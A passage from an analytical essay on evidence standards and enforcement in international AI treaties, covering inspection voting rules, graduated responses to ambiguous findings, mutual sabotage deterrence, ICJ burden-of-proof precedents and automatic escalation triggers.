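| Nuclear test ban | 30 of 51 | About 29% |
| November 2025 agreement | 2 of 2 | 50% |

The members hold the same range of views in every row, so the voting rule alone moves the threshold from 13 to 50 per cent. Abstaining also has opposite effects under the two existing treaties. A country that stays silent to avoid offending anyone helps to prevent an inspection under the test ban but helps one go ahead under the chemical treaty.

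In A's original ladder, the threshold for closer monitoring was 2.4 per cent, and an inspection could halve A's expected loss at a probability of 26.9 per cent. On those figures, the chemical treaty's rule is the best of the four. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on that treaty and quote its provision giving each member the right to request one, but they replaced its default with a requirement for consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of itself, however probable the violation. The chemical treaty bars both the accuser and the accused from the vote.

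If the council had only two members, barring the accused from voting would leave the accuser to decide alone. Each country would have the same right, and the limit of 20 inspections a year would stop either from using it constantly. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia similarly allowed each side 18 inspections a year without a vote, although only at declared sites.

An annual limit on inspections affects how much evidence A needs to inspect a building. Suppose the limit is 20, A's screening flags 100 buildings in B, and one of them houses the violation. Inspecting 20 at random would have a 20 per cent chance of including that building. A should instead rank the buildings by likelihood ratio and inspect the top 20, so a building is inspected only if the evidence against it is stronger than the evidence against the 21st.

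A low formal threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the procedure. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no country requested a challenge inspection. A government may worry about revealing its sources, provoking a request in return, or looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Votes can also depend more on alliances than on evidence. A 15-member council with five permanent seats would include both American and Chinese allies, some of whom would vote the same way whatever satellite images showed.

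### What to do with an ambiguous finding

The two drafts leave a wide gap between asking for an explanation and finding a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* fills this gap with graduated steps for handling inconclusive findings, such as a whistleblower's comment that hints at a violation or a technical anomaly that might have an innocent cause.

1. The verifier asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
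2. It investigates the suspicious site or company more closely, with more random samples, interviews or satellite passes.
3. It uses more intrusive methods, such as letting people inspect records that only automated programs could read before.
4. In extreme cases, it demands that some or all of the country's AI clusters stop while it investigates.
5. The enforcing countries apply part of a penalty, or apply the full penalty with some probability.

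The order makes sense under the threshold rule because the early steps do little harm to an innocent country and usually produce better evidence. They also give countries a reason to keep good records, since a close investigation is a nuisance. The third step risks exposing secrets more than it seems to. A compliance test that answers only yes or no reveals almost nothing else, but a few kilobytes of output could give away a valuable algorithm. The fourth step switches off only declared clusters, so it does not stop a run at a hidden one.

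The paper does not assign probabilities to these steps, but it gives 90 per cent as an example of how sure a verifier might be that a country is complying. The remaining 10 per cent chance of a violation would justify closer monitoring on A's ladder, but not a pause.

Partial penalties are the most debatable step. They are meant to deter a country from splitting one large violation into several small ones, each too ambiguous to punish. Suppose each small violation is worth 15 to B, the full penalty is 50, and the probability of guilt never rises above 40 per cent. If the enforcing countries punish only near-certain violations, B gains 15 every time. If they impose 40 per cent of the full penalty, B loses 20 each time, which is more than it gained. But when the probability of guilt is 40 per cent, six in ten of the countries penalised are innocent.

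Adding up the evidence from several findings is often better than imposing partial penalties. If each finding has a likelihood ratio of 3 and their errors are independent, a 10 per cent prior probability of a violation rises to 25 per cent after one finding, 50 per cent after two and 75 per cent after three. A country that splits up its violation therefore becomes easier to catch with each attempt. Partial penalties are more useful when the findings share a source of error, because further findings then add little evidence.

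Daley wants the parties to decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and to agree on graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access. Agreeing in advance would make it harder for opponents to raise the standard later, as American officials did over Soviet nuclear tests. Daley would also have independent teams test the monitoring methods against agreed threats and report their results with confidence intervals. Those tests could supply the error rates that A lacked.

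Governments would still have to agree on who interprets the results. Daley points out that a cryptographic protocol can limit what a message reveals but doesn't determine who should judge ambiguous evidence. If A and B choose the judges only after the alarm at the dam, each will know which experts are likely to take its side.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that even without a treaty, a country that bids for AI dominance can already expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The responses they describe escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, overt sabotage and then physical attacks on data centres. They want the AI powers to make these steps clear to each other, and they see inspections as a way to rely less on spies.

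They set no standard for the evidence a government needs before it moves up a step. The decision depends on whether it believes that a rival's project poses an unacceptable risk. Such a risk would be harder to establish than a treaty violation, because there is no agreed limit to compare the project with. The government would have to judge how capable the rival's next model will be and what the rival intends to do with it, and both judgements would depend heavily on the government's prior beliefs.

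Covert sabotage may require less evidence than a strike, because a mistake that stays secret is less likely to start a war. But states will be tempted to use it on weak evidence, which would undermine deterrence. If state A sabotaged 60 per cent of state B's dangerous projects and 30 per cent of its harmless ones, avoiding dangerous projects would reduce B's risk of sabotage by only 30 percentage points. B might not notice the pattern either, since large training runs often fail without sabotage.

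*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a system of mutual sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat can restrain only governments that already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who doesn't recognize it. Inspections and published limits make these conditions easier to meet, so a stable system of sabotage would need much of what a treaty provides.

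### Do graver charges need stronger proof?

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, demands stronger proof for graver charges. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain accused Albania of arranging for Yugoslavia to lay them. In 1949 the court rejected that charge because Britain's evidence did not reach the degree of certainty that such a grave accusation required. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn ships. The judges accepted indirect evidence that Albania knew, since a country's control over its own territory makes direct proof hard for others to get. But they required that evidence to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

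The court took a similar approach in its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide. It required "fully conclusive" evidence and found that Bosnia had not provided it, but it did find that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

An AI agreement could likewise treat ordering a forbidden run and failing to stop one as separate violations. The accusing state could then demand a pause after proving only that the other state failed to stop a run.

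However, the court's principle can mislead governments that are considering preventive action. A court usually rules years after the event, too late to prevent the harm, so the main effect of a mistake is to condemn an innocent country. The graver the charge, the more that condemnation damages the country. A government that suspects an unfinished training run can still stop it. A graver danger increases $S$, the loss that stopping the run would prevent, and so lowers the threshold of evidence for a pause. Governments should demand stronger proof for harsher responses, but a graver suspicion does not always justify a harsher response.

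The court has also ruled on the use of force. The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 and claimed self-defence, in one case because a mine had damaged an American warship. In 2003 the court called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and ruled that the United States had not justified its attacks. Neither existing suspicion of Iran nor a sense of urgency shifted the burden of proof to Iran.

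Both AI drafts base the use of force on the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training even a very dangerous model is an armed attack. Members could agree to tolerate such strikes against one another, but they could not waive the rights of countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The bombing shows that states sometimes act this way, but its legality is disputed.

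### Published numbers or deliberate ambiguity

The evidence clauses in both drafts contain no probabilities. Thresholds could be added, such as a 20 per cent probability of a violation for a pause and 85 per cent for a strike. These would show how much more evidence a strike requires than a pause, but governments could easily manipulate the numbers. No instrument can measure the probability of a violation, so a government that wanted to strike could raise its prior probability until the final estimate exceeded 85 per cent.

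It is better for an agreement to publish details that both sides can check, such as which test inspectors will use, how often it gives a false alarm, and how many independent alarms lead to an inspection. Honest countries could then avoid setting off the alarms, and other governments could see whether an accuser had followed the rule.

Published thresholds help violators stay just below them. If state B knows that state A will strike only when it is more than 85 per cent confident of a violation, B could run its project so that the evidence never takes A beyond 75. If B knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent, the same project would have an even chance of provoking a strike. Ambiguity therefore deters most where a violator can control how guilty it looks. But it also frightens countries that are complying, because they can't tell how much suspicion is dangerous.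 I think that drawback is tolerable if only the conditions for force are kept somewhat vague, and that the conditions for questions and inspections should be clear, because these will be far more common and do little harm.

The rules for reporting AI accidents show how a precise threshold can miss serious cases. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined a Californian law under which one kind of critical incident requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both limits. They prefer several moderate thresholds and would count incidents with the same root cause together, as EU rules for banks already do.

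### Automatic triggers

Gomez and colleagues also favour a short list of events that lead to escalation without debate about their severity. The World Health Organization has such a list, under which even a single case of smallpox must be reported. Gomez and colleagues would use automatic triggers when there is little time to intervene, the harm would probably be severe and irreversible, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. A suspected training run could meet all three conditions.

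In a test on ten incidents, a framework with automatic triggers escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. So even with automatic triggers, somebody still has to judge some cases.

For an AI agreement, the best triggers would be missed deadlines, because anyone can verify them. A suspected state that has not answered after five days, or has not admitted inspectors after 24 hours, has broken the rules regardless of what its chips were doing. The parties could agree in advance to stop chip sales to that state until it complies. Under both current drafts, the council would first have to find a violation, and in the two-member version the suspected state could block that finding.

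An automatic response also prevents a government from ignoring an alarm because it trusts the suspected state or fears a quarrel. That advantage disappears when the response is hard to reverse. If three alarms automatically triggered a missile strike, an unnoticed error common to all three sensors could cause one, and so could a third country that knew how to set off the alarms.
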